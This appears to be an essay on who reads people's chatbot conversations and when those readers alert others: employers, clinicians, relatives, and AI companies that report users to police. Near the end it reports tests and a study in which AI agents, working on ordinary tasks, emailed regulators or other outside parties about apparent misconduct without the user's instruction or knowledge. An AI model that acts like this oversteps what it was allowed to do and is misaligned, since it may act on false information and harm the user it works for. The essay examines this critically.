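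Suppose a saleswoman pastes three of her manager's late-night messages into the company chatbot and asks, "Is this harassment, and can I report him without him knowing?" The chatbot can explain what harassment is and help her write down dates, but her question is now in the company's records.

If the company uses automatic flags, the software may detect sexual or threatening language in the messages she pasted and send her prompt to a reviewer, even though her manager wrote the offending words. A good reviewer would see that she needs help and contact her discreetly, but a careless one might forward the prompt to her department, where her manager would see it. A company should therefore keep line managers out of the review and give reviewers a separate route for messages like hers.

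The company has its own interest in handling this well. Under the US Supreme Court's rulings in *Faragher* and *Ellerth* (1998), an employer can sometimes avoid liability for harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct it, and the victim unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. If a reviewer has read her prompt and done nothing, the company's claim of reasonable care looks weak. But telling the chatbot may not count as a complaint, so the chatbot needs to tell her where to file one, including with a government agency, because US deadlines can be as short as 180 days.

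If she later sues, the company's lawyers can search her chats, subject to any legal privilege. They might find that she first asked whether she was overreacting, and use her doubt against her. A colleague who asked a friend the same thing in person would leave no record. This is a good reason for her to use a personal account on her own phone, but a person in distress tends to use whichever assistant is already open on her screen.

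She might also ask the chatbot to help her and two colleagues write a joint letter about the manager. In the United States, the letter would probably count as protected collective activity, so punishing them for it would be illegal. Anyone with access to the logs could still read it.

### A wellbeing chatbot that the employer pays for

Some employers buy staff a separate chatbot for stress, sleep or low mood because they want healthier employees and fewer days of sick leave. Staff are supposed to tell this chatbot things they would hide from the company, so it is useful only if they believe the company won't find out.

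An employer can reasonably ask whether people use a service it pays for. Totals would show this, but they can also reveal information about one person. Suppose a monthly report shows that three of the 12 users in one office talked about alcohol in May. In June one more person signs up, and the figure rises to four of 13. Anyone who knows who joined can guess that the new user is probably the fourth. A rule against reporting on fewer than ten people would not have prevented this. Yearly, rounded figures for the whole company would be much safer.

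Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act generally let an employer receive medical information from a voluntary health programme only as totals that are unlikely to identify anyone. If a wellbeing chatbot is part of the company's health insurance plan, HIPAA also stops the plan from giving the employer a worker's records for employment decisions. One that the company buys separately may fall outside HIPAA, and few employees would know which kind they have.

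In the EU, a wellbeing chatbot that checks an employee's voice for stress could break the ban on emotion recognition. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the medical exception is narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems that detect burnout. The ban doesn't apply to a chatbot that uses only text, but what the employee types about his health is still especially sensitive data under data protection law.

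The technical setup matters as much as these rules. If a company builds its wellbeing chatbot inside its own ChatGPT or Copilot workspace, the conversations will probably be stored with the workspace's other chats, where the same people can search them. An outside supplier can keep conversations from the employer, as long as its contract forbids sharing individual ones and the employee doesn't have to log in through a monitored browser. If he seems to be in danger, the supplier can contact a clinician or crisis service without telling his manager. The employee with the drinking problem could then ask his question before deciding what to tell the company.

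## Clinicians and carers as overseers

Unlike an employer who reads an employee's conversation with a chatbot, a doctor who reads a patient's has a duty to keep it confidential, and she usually shares the patient's aim of getting better. Patients can still have reasons to hide things from her. If the patient with the persistent cough told her doctor two years ago that she had given up smoking, but she still smokes, she has a reason to hide it from her hospital's chatbot. Patients keep this sort of thing from doctors so often that a hospital can't assume they will be as open with a chatbot that reports to a clinician as with one that doesn't.

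### What patients keep from their doctors

Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked 4,510 American adults whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things, such as that they weren't taking a medicine as instructed (*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, 2018). The share who had was 81% in one sample, with an average age of 36, and 61% in the other, of people aged 50 and over.

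Both groups most often hid that they disagreed with the clinician's advice (46% of the younger sample and 31% of the older one). Many had also hidden that they didn't understand the clinician's instructions, and 14% of the younger sample and 9% of the older one had concealed taking someone else's prescription medicine. These figures come from online volunteers and include anyone who had ever withheld the information, even once. People in worse health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something, although doing so puts them at the greatest risk.

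The reasons people gave for withholding information matter more for chatbots than the totals do. The most common was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which the younger sample gave for 82% of the things they had withheld and the older sample for 64%. A patient might well find it easier to admit to smoking ten cigarettes a day if nobody is there to show disapproval. But for about a third of the things they withheld, people didn't want the information in their medical record, and for about 13% they didn't want the clinician to tell their family. A chatbot that sends the doctor a transcript doesn't help with either worry. It may make the worry about the medical record worse, because a doctor who is told something in person can decide not to write it down.

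### How g-AMIE reports to a physician

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a system in which the clinician's role is unusually explicit. AMIE is Google's research chatbot for medical diagnosis. The version called g-AMIE (for "guardrailed") questions the patient but leaves all individual advice to a physician, who reads the results later. It works like this:

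1. The chatbot asks about the patient's symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family and habits. It keeps a running summary and uses it to choose the next question.
2. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it doesn't reveal, and asks further questions to decide between them.
3. Before each reply goes out, a second program checks it for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation for this particular patient. The program can rewrite the reply up to three times.
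4. The chatbot reads a summary back to the patient, asks for corrections and questions, and says that a physician will receive the transcript.
5. A third program writes a clinical note containing the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
6. The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft side by side. She can edit the note and the draft, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

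The researchers tested the system on 60 invented cases. An actor played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rules as g-AMIE. More experienced physicians acted as overseers without knowing who had questioned the patient.

| Result | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
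|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Listed warning signs that the questions covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| First diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overseer sent the drafted message, edited or not | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the humans. Doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and are used to sharing it, and nobody had trained the doctors in this study to withhold it.

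The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13, but the overseers reliably caught details that the system had invented. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

One published example shows why somebody has to read the report promptly. An actor playing a 47-year-old called Amy Zhang mentioned that her vomit looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The chatbot, which was not allowed to give advice, told her that a doctor would review the conversation and that she would get instructions by email. The overseeing physician added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting came back. A real patient would not have received this warning until the email arrived.

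### When the patient learns who will read it

Amy, a patient who calls the chatbot g-AMIE "Doctor", describes her drinking, her years of smoking and her diet before it tells her that another doctor will see what she has typed. A doctor who treats adolescents explains the limits of confidentiality before asking anything sensitive, but g-AMIE gives the equivalent information at the end. Moving that one-sentence notice to the start would fix this. Some patients would then say less, but only those who would have minded finding out afterwards.

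The trial couldn't measure this effect, because an actor with an invented history has no secrets of her own to protect.

In a later study of AMIE at a Boston clinic, real patients knew more about the oversight. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) had 100 adults chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The patients gave written consent and shared their screens over a video call with a physician, who stayed out of sight but could step in. The clinician they were due to see, who wasn't always their usual doctor, received the transcript and a summary.

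No conversation had to stop for safety reasons, and patients mostly rated the chatbot well. They were more often neutral about whether they trusted it to keep their information confidential and whether it was honest and trustworthy. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether anyone held back because a physician was watching. Two patients did turn out to want to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart, one a pregnancy-related matter and the other mental health. The researchers had to exclude them, but a clinic might count it as a success when a chatbot brings out the real reason for a visit.

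Clinicians also don't always see the assistant's report. They returned surveys for 60 of the visits, and in 16 of those they said they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary. Staff were emailing the documents, and Brodeur and colleagues expect a system built into the clinic's records to work better. Until it does, a patient who has finally told the assistant that she still smokes may see a doctor who doesn't know, and assume the doctor is being tactful by not mentioning it. Doctors should say at the start of the visit whether they have read the conversation.

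### Do people tell a machine more?

Companies that sell medical chatbots often argue that people confide more in a machine. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues at the University of Southern California published in 2014. Participants answered personal questions from an animated woman on a screen. *It's Only a Computer*, a conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues that appears to cover the same experiment, reports that the researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. They told the others that she was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in the next room could see and hear them. Separately, they varied whether a program or a person was really in control.

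People who believed the interviewer was a machine were less afraid of a negative judgment than the others (an average score of 16.5, against 18.6) and tried less hard to make a good impression. The difference in fear was modest, at about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Who really controlled the interviewer made no difference to either measure. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas’s Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025) reports that, in the journal article, observers also judged those who believed they were talking to a machine more willing to open up, and facial-recognition software detected more willingness to show sadness.

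The researchers recruited 239 people but analysed only 154. The people they dropped included participants who didn't believe what they had heard about the interviewer, so the effect on ordinary, more sceptical patients could be smaller.

This experiment supports only medical chatbots whose conversations nobody else reads, though people often cite it in favour of medical chatbots in general. Participants relaxed because they thought no one was listening. "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there," said one who had heard about the colleague next door. A hospital that sends transcripts to doctors could get the same candour by not telling patients about the doctors, but the patients would then be confiding in the false belief that nobody else would read what they said.

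People may be less inhibited by someone who will read their answers later than by someone who is listening live. Gratch and colleagues cite survey research in which people were more honest when they wrote down their answers and sealed them in an envelope than when they told the interviewer directly, even though they knew that someone would eventually read the answers. This counts in favour of g-AMIE's arrangement over a live observer. But the patient with the cough will have to face her doctor, who is not a stranger to her as a survey researcher would be.

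Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, looked more directly at what happens when answers go on a record. They studied American National Guard members just back from a year in Afghanistan, who have to fill in a health form for their military file. The form includes three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The 24 people in the analysis reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on an anonymous copy and 0.79 to a virtual interviewer.

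The record seems to explain little of that gap, since the anonymous form did hardly better than the official one. The interviewer also asked more open questions, such as "Can you tell me about any bad dreams", which may draw out more than a tick box. When the researchers used identical wording with 126 service members and veterans, the interviewer drew out 1.21 symptoms against 1.05 on an anonymous form, a smaller gap that could easily be chance. A much larger army study that Lucas and colleagues cite did find that soldiers reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms anonymously as on the official form. But it compared different groups, and those who chose to answer anonymously may have differed from the rest.

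Later experiments with chatbots had mixed results. In *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, participants rated their disclosures as equally intimate whether they were talking to a chatbot or a human. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment with the opposite result to Lucas's, but it had only 22 participants. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) tested interviews led by a language model. Five of its 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed, but some gave shallower answers because they had no listener to keep interested.

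Familiarity with chatbots may explain some of the disagreement. In 2014 few people had ever had a real conversation with a computer, and by now many have read news stories about companies keeping their chats. None of these experiments told people that a chatbot would pass their words to their own doctor, so a hospital would still need to learn how knowing this affects what patients disclose. It could randomly vary what it tells patients beforehand about who will read their answers, then compare how many mention smoking, drinking or missed medicines.

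### Therapy chatbots between sessions

A therapist sees most patients for an hour a week or less. A chatbot can help them practise exercises between sessions and send the therapist transcripts, scores or alerts.

In a 2025 study at five NHS talking-therapy services in England, 150 patients in group therapy used a chatbot from the company Limbic between sessions, while 94 used ordinary workbooks. The chatbot users attended more sessions and recovered more often. But patients were not randomly assigned, so the chatbot users may have been more motivated from the start. The study also didn't separately measure what a therapist gains from seeing the conversations.

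Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, was tested in a randomised trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Staff monitored all of Therabot's responses and, as Brodeur and colleagues note, contacted participants if a reply was inappropriate or someone seemed to be in danger, so the trial tested the chatbot together with its human monitors. Mo, a medical chatbot from the French company Alan, is supervised even more closely, since a doctor must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. In both cases the readers are mainly checking the chatbot, whereas a therapist who reads her own patient's chats is mainly learning about the patient.

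A score protects more of the patient's privacy than a transcript, but it can mislead. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions worth up to three points each, and the last is about thoughts of death or self-harm. Suppose a patient starts sleeping and eating better, and his total falls from 14 to 11 while his answer to the last question rises from zero to two. A therapist who receives only the total will think he is improving, so she needs to receive his answer to the last question separately.

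A transcript of the patient's conversations with the chatbot would show his therapist the answer, but it would also show her the evening he typed, "I only said the breathing exercise helped because she looked so pleased." A good therapist would want to know that, and the patients in Levy's survey hid disagreement with their clinician more often than anything else. But he typed it because she wasn't there. If he expects her to read what he types, he will probably be as polite to the chatbot as he is to her.

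A better arrangement would let the chatbot draft a short list of topics before each session and let the patient cross out anything he doesn't want to send. Alerts about immediate danger could stay outside his control, provided he knew about them from the first day. The therapist would miss some things, as she already does.

### Companions for older people

A companion chatbot for an older person usually reports to someone with no professional duty of confidentiality. ElliQ, a talking tabletop device from Intuition Robotics, chats with people who live alone and reminds them to take their medicines. The company also offers an app that updates relatives on how the person is doing. Another service, inTouch, phones older people with an AI voice and sends a summary of the call to the relative who arranged it.

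The relative often pays, chooses the settings and reads the reports, so she resembles the employer in some respects, but she also usually loves the user. The user may gain a great deal too. A daughter who lives 200 miles away may worry less, and push less hard for a care home, if she knows that her mother is up and talking each morning. Many older people would accept some monitoring to stay in their own homes.

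Whether they would accept a report probably depends on its content. A neighbour might pass on "She was cheerful and talked about the garden" but not "She said she finds your visits tiring", although an honest summary of the same call could include both.

### A patient who wants her drug use left out

Suppose a woman with back pain tells a clinic's chatbot that she has been taking a friend's oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and asks it to leave that out of her doctor's summary. The doctor may be about to prescribe diazepam, a sedative sometimes used for muscle spasm. Taken together, the two drugs can fatally slow her breathing.

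In a system like g-AMIE, leaving the oxycodone out of the summary would not hide it from the doctor, who also has the full transcript. If the chatbot agreed to leave it out and said nothing more, the patient would go into her appointment believing that the doctor didn't know. The chatbot has to tell her that the doctor can read the whole conversation.

If the clinic sends only the summary, leaving the drug out would keep it from the doctor, but it could also mislead her. The g-AMIE note has a heading for the patient's drug history, and the program writes "N/A" there if the transcript doesn't cover it. A doctor who read "N/A" could reasonably conclude that the patient takes no drugs, and she might prescribe the diazepam with more confidence than if she had seen no summary.

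If the chatbot reported the oxycodone anyway, the patient and anyone she warned would type nothing about such drugs at their next visits, and the doctor would have neither the fact nor any hint of it. Reporting might still be best for this visit, since her life may depend on it. But she was also free to say nothing in the first place, and a doctor wouldn't normally search her handbag to find out.

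The chatbot should first explain that the combination can kill, because the patient may not know. It could also ask what worries her. If she fears a lecture, it can offer to word the entry plainly. It can help less if she fears having the information on record, because other clinicians and insurers may see her file, and the special American protection for addiction records mostly covers treatment programmes. If she still refuses, the summary could state that she preferred not to discuss all her medicines. That reveals a little, so the chatbot should show her the sentence before sending it. But it prompts the doctor to ask before prescribing anything, and the patient can then decide what to answer.

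### A mother with early dementia

Suppose a 78-year-old woman with early dementia talks to a companion device every day, and her daughter gets a report every evening. The mother agreed to this in March, but by June she has forgotten and talks to the device as if the conversations were private.

Her agreement may still have been valid. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions and tests her ability one decision at a time. She has to understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice, but she needs to remember the information only long enough to decide. The harder problem is that the reports continue after she has forgotten agreeing to them. Because she no longer knows about them, she can't change her mind and switch them off as a healthy user could.

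The device could remind her at the start of each conversation that her daughter, Anna, gets a note in the evening. Some days this may upset her, and she may talk less. It would also give her a new chance to object. If she objects and understands what she is refusing, Anna has no right to overrule her. Even a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, the document that lets a relative decide on someone's behalf, takes effect only when the person can't make the decision herself.

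Anna should also be careful about how much of the report she believes. The assistant may report that her mother had lunch and took her pills only because her mother said so, and a person with dementia can be sincerely wrong about both. A pill dispenser that records when it opens would be more reliable, and it wouldn't need to pass on anything her mother said. Conversations are better evidence of decline, and a report that her mother asked what day it was nine times, up from twice in March, could help her doctor a good deal. Anna would also learn something about her mother's mind that her mother may not know, which is a reason to send the report to the doctor first.

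Eventually the mother won't be able to decide about the reports. Whoever decides for her must then act in her best interests, take account of her past and present wishes, and consider whether a less restrictive option would do. She should be asked about those wishes when she sets up the device. She might want Anna to hear about falls, missed pills and nights when she wanders, but not to hear what she says about her late husband. If the device can't separate the two, Anna could turn off the daily summaries, keep the alerts, and call in the evening to ask how the day went.

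## The threshold for reporting, and overseers who are a danger

If Anna turns off her mother's daily summaries and keeps the alerts, somebody has to decide how serious a danger must be before an alert goes out. American therapists have worked under a legal rule on this for 50 years, and courts are now hearing arguments about whether a similar rule applies to AI companies.

### What *Tarasoff* requires of a therapist

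In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers detained him but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take the matter further. Nobody warned the woman or her parents. The patient killed her about two months after he had confided in the psychologist.

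In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists of the patient who killed her. A therapist's duty begins when he concludes that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, or when the standards of his profession should have led him to that conclusion. He must then take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim, which may mean warning her, warning someone likely to tell her, or calling the police, depending on the case. The psychologist had called the police, but the court still let the case go ahead. A therapist may break a confidence only if this is necessary to avert the danger, and he must do it discreetly.

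Psychiatrists' organisations told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority replied that the lives warnings might save justified the risk of giving unnecessary ones, and that a therapist who used ordinary professional skill would not be liable for a wrong prediction. Justice Mosk agreed that therapists could be liable for doing too little about a killing they had predicted. He objected to liability for failing to predict one, because he saw no reliable professional standard for such predictions.

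Later law mostly narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood without saying which one. A 1985 California statute limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. According to Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, a California therapist now meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. She counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four that do neither. In 2016, however, Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named.

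*Tarasoff* is also about danger to other people. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a woman who had killed herself sued her psychiatrist for not telling them she was suicidal, and a California appeals court refused to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to such cases. An alert to a father about his daughter's self-harm therefore needs another justification, such as her agreement when they linked accounts or a statute like Adam's Law.

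### Why the duty does not simply pass to AI companies

The campus police knew about the threat and had detained the patient, but the court found that they had no duty to warn anyone because they had no special relationship with him or with the woman. Since knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to warn, someone who sues an AI company for failing to warn has to persuade a court that the company's relationship with its user resembles a therapist's with a patient.

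In December 2026, OpenAI told a court that it has no "special duty to warn" like a psychotherapist's, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also denied a duty to warn in a case about a 2025 shooting in Florida (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Yet OpenAI's founder has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the same confidentiality as those with a therapist, as Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) recounts. The *Tarasoff* majority wrote that a therapist's "protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", so it would be odd for OpenAI to get a therapist's confidentiality without a therapist's duties.

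Lior thinks a limited duty to report would be a good idea. An AI company promises its users less confidentiality than a therapist promises patients, so the law could require it to report more readily. But she sees serious obstacles. Moderators lack a therapist's training, and even therapists predict violence badly. Users often write about violence in general, with no identifiable victim to warn. A broad duty might lead companies to monitor every user, or to stop checking conversations so that they never learn of a threat. She would start with conversations that software has already flagged, and she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

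A duty limited in this way seems workable for a company that already has reviewers. It doesn't specify how dangerous a flagged conversation must look before someone reports it, and that threshold is harder for a company to set than for a therapist because the company has many more users than a therapist has patients.

### A million teenagers

Suppose software checks the conversations of 1,000,000 teenagers over a month, and 1,000 of them are in acute danger of harming themselves. The software detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. All the rates are invented.

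| Stage | In danger | Not in danger | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teenagers | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by software | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 720 | about 250 | 74% |

The software wrongly flags only one in 200 safe teenagers, but just one flag in about seven is correct. There are 999 safe teenagers for every one in danger, so false flags outnumber correct ones even though the software detects most of those in danger. After review, three in four alerts are correct, but review also discards the flags on 80 teenagers who were in danger, in addition to the 200 the software missed.

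The review also reduces privacy, which the last row of the table doesn't show. To send 720 correct alerts, reviewers open the conversations of 4,995 teenagers who were in no danger, about seven for each correct alert. One may have been writing a short story, and another may have mentioned, a few lines above the flagged sentence, that she thinks she is gay. If the software makes new mistakes every month, strangers will have read the chats of about 58,000 safe teenagers by the end of a year, and most of those teenagers will never find out.

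Without the review, parents would get 80 more correct alerts and 4,745 more wrong ones. Dropping the review would be better only if a correct alert did more than 59 times as much good as a wrong one did harm. This is conceivable for a gentle message to a kind parent, but much less so for a visit from the police.

Tests of ChatGPT's parent alerts suggest that real detection rates may be well below 80%. Models handle explicit statements better than vague ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death lately, and the chatbot treated it as a philosophical question.

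Reports of planned violence would be wrong far more often because planned violence is much rarer. If ten of the million teenagers were planning a serious attack and the error rates stayed the same, reviewers would pass on about seven correct reports and 250 wrong ones. About 97% of the people the police visited would be harmless. To make even half the reports correct, reviewers would have to pass on only about one in 35 of those wrong reports while still passing on the seven correct ones. This is a strong reason to set a higher threshold for calling the police than for alerting a parent, but a high threshold will miss some attackers.

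### The account that OpenAI banned

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but decided not to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff made no report because they did not see "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself.

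Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and their families are suing OpenAI in California for negligence (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia, where *Tarasoff* isn't binding, to hear the cases. The province has sued too, and alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If the allegation is true, better software or reviewers would not have helped, because the people who had read the conversations did not make the final decision.

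The ban achieved little because the attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. A company that bans a dangerous user without telling anyone may know less about her afterwards. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny. These figures support the company's claim that the chatbot behaved properly, but they may also help the plaintiffs, because so many refusals to one person were warning signs.

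Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have received it more than seven months earlier, and in the *Tarasoff* case officers met the patient and let him go.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account if it found it today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still gives the standard as an "imminent and credible" risk. An attack that came more than seven months later is hard to call imminent, so the company is either using the word loosely or judging the case with hindsight. Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) reports that Canada's minister asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer each one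 to the police. Such a review might find another attacker, but it would almost certainly also lead to reports about many people who had only been briefly angry.

### Anthropic's calls to the police

One Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the man told a local newspaper he had been joking and that police had not arrested him by early September.

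Later that month a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, human reviewers reported them, and deputies arrested her at home, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). She faces a felony charge. She told investigators that she uses AI like a diary.

The Florida law covers written threats of a mass shooting that another person may be able to see. A court may have to decide whether a message to a chatbot counts, which is easier to argue when human reviewers can read it. If it does count, a user could commit a crime by typing a threat she never meant to carry out or show anyone, so users need to know about the reviewers. This risk doesn't make the report wrong, since a threat followed by a new gun would worry most people.

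Anthropic was the target in most of the known cases. It gave the FBI the messages and data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters, and police who visited him found nothing dangerous (Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026)). The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports by the company that year over threats to its staff and offices. Five of the reports were about Claude conversations, and the company sometimes reported users even though its security staff doubted the threat. Anthropic is entitled to protect its employees. But a company will naturally be quicker to report a threat against its chief executive than one against a user's former wife, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic applies the same standard to both.

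Anthropic's privacy policy, as Constantin quotes it, allows the company to share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The danger doesn't have to be imminent, and because the policy only permits sharing, users can't tell from it what the company will do. Brinsa doesn't object to either of the two reports he describes, but he complains that outsiders can't see who makes these decisions, how fast, or by what threshold.

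### Published rules for escalation

New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed requiring chatbot companies to write, publish and follow a policy for dealing with violent plans, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*. Reports to the authorities would be for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, and a person would review every report. Companies would keep their discretion over conversations that were worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users in crisis to 988, the American suicide crisis line. They would have no general duty to monitor, but the law would require them to carry out their policy in good faith.

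The word "specific" may exclude dangerous users who don't name a target or a date, which is why OpenAI dropped a similar requirement. A careful attacker could also read a published threshold and stay below it, though many of the people companies report are not careful. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing the kinds of danger they report and who decides, while keeping secret the signals their software looks for.

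Others object to involving the state. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state" (BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a law made companies search chats for the police, a court might treat them as the government's agents and exclude the evidence from trial. The New York proposal partly avoids this problem by imposing no general duty to monitor. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* recommends that Canada regulate chatbots but warns against starting with reports to the police, because these reports raise constitutional and privacy concerns and draw attention away from how companies design their products.

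Liability could also make companies overreact. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that chatbots will respond to any hint of distress by giving a crisis number or ending the conversation. The same problem applies to police reports, because a company that might pay damages for staying silent, but nothing for reporting a harmless person, will report too many people. A good law would need to give wrongly reported users some remedy, or at least make companies count how many users they wrongly report.

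The public can't currently count the reports that AI companies make about users on their own initiative. The figures for July to December 2025 in OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* include ten emergency requests, one of which led the company to disclose data. They don't include reports that OpenAI made without a request. Companies could publish how many users they reported, how many of those the police considered dangerous, and how long each report took.

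### Rules, reviewers or the model

A fixed rule is the easiest of the three ways to decide. Khanmigo follows one when it emails an adult about every exchange that its moderation system flags. A child can learn the rule in advance, and nobody at the company can bend it for an important customer. But the rule makes no exception when the child is quoting a threat rather than making one, or when the adult is the person the child fears.

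Human reviewers can do both if they read enough, but they are slow, expensive and intrusive. Anthropic's first report took from Friday to Tuesday, a dangerous delay if someone really has a rifle. Reviewers' managers may also overrule them, as British Columbia alleges happened at OpenAI.

The model has some advantages over both. It has already read the conversation, so letting it judge doesn't expose the user to another reader, and it can ask her what she meant. But models have reported people when nobody asked them to, for reasons that look unreliable.

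When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described tests in which the model could send emails and had instructions to act boldly. In one, the model worked for a fictional drug company, found what looked like falsified safety data from a trial, and emailed US regulators on its own initiative. Anthropic warned that a model with incomplete or misleading information could get such a decision wrong.

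Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied this behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They gave models ordinary tasks in staged settings that contained evidence of misconduct, and recorded whether the models told an outside party without the user's instruction or knowledge. Rates varied widely between model families. Prompting a model to act morally raised them substantially, while giving it a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered them. Models could therefore respond differently to the same misconduct. When a user's safety or freedom is at stake, the decision to report should not depend on how much other work the model has been given.

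A model is also easy to deceive. Someone who knows a user's password can type a false confession into their account. A reviewer could be fooled too, but can check when the message arrived and from which device. In their constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to basically rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now, because its judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes could be serious.

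This objection is weaker when a model passes a conversation to reviewers under a rule its users know. The model could first ask the user what she meant, as the Alongside chatbot does, and reviewers would then read fewer harmless conversations. A person should still decide whether to contact anyone outside the company, because someone has to be accountable for the result.

### When the overseer is the danger

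Suppose the girl has been skipping lunch to save money, because her father hits her and she wants to leave. An alert about her eating would give him a reason to watch her more closely. If he asked what she was doing with her lunch money, he might discover her plan.

This problem is too common for a company to ignore. Parents make up about three-quarters of the people whom US child protection agencies identify as having abused or neglected a child. If one in ten of the endangered teenagers in the calculation above were in danger because of the parent who receives the alerts, 72 of the 720 correct alerts would go to the person causing the harm, and the software would record them as successes.

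Adam's Law will forbid alerts before harm occurs if they risk serious harm to the child, but the company first has to recognise the risk. "My dad will kill me" is usually a figure of speech, and a reviewer who reads only tonight's conversation can't tell when it isn't. The girl may have described her father's violence four months ago. To protect her, the reviewer would have to search her older conversations, which intrudes more than the original review. The company could avoid much of this by asking her, "Is it safe for your father to know?"

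She may say no because she is embarrassed or doesn't want help, so someone should get the alert whatever she says, and her answer should affect only who gets it. If she is lying, an aunt hears about it instead of her father, which does little harm.

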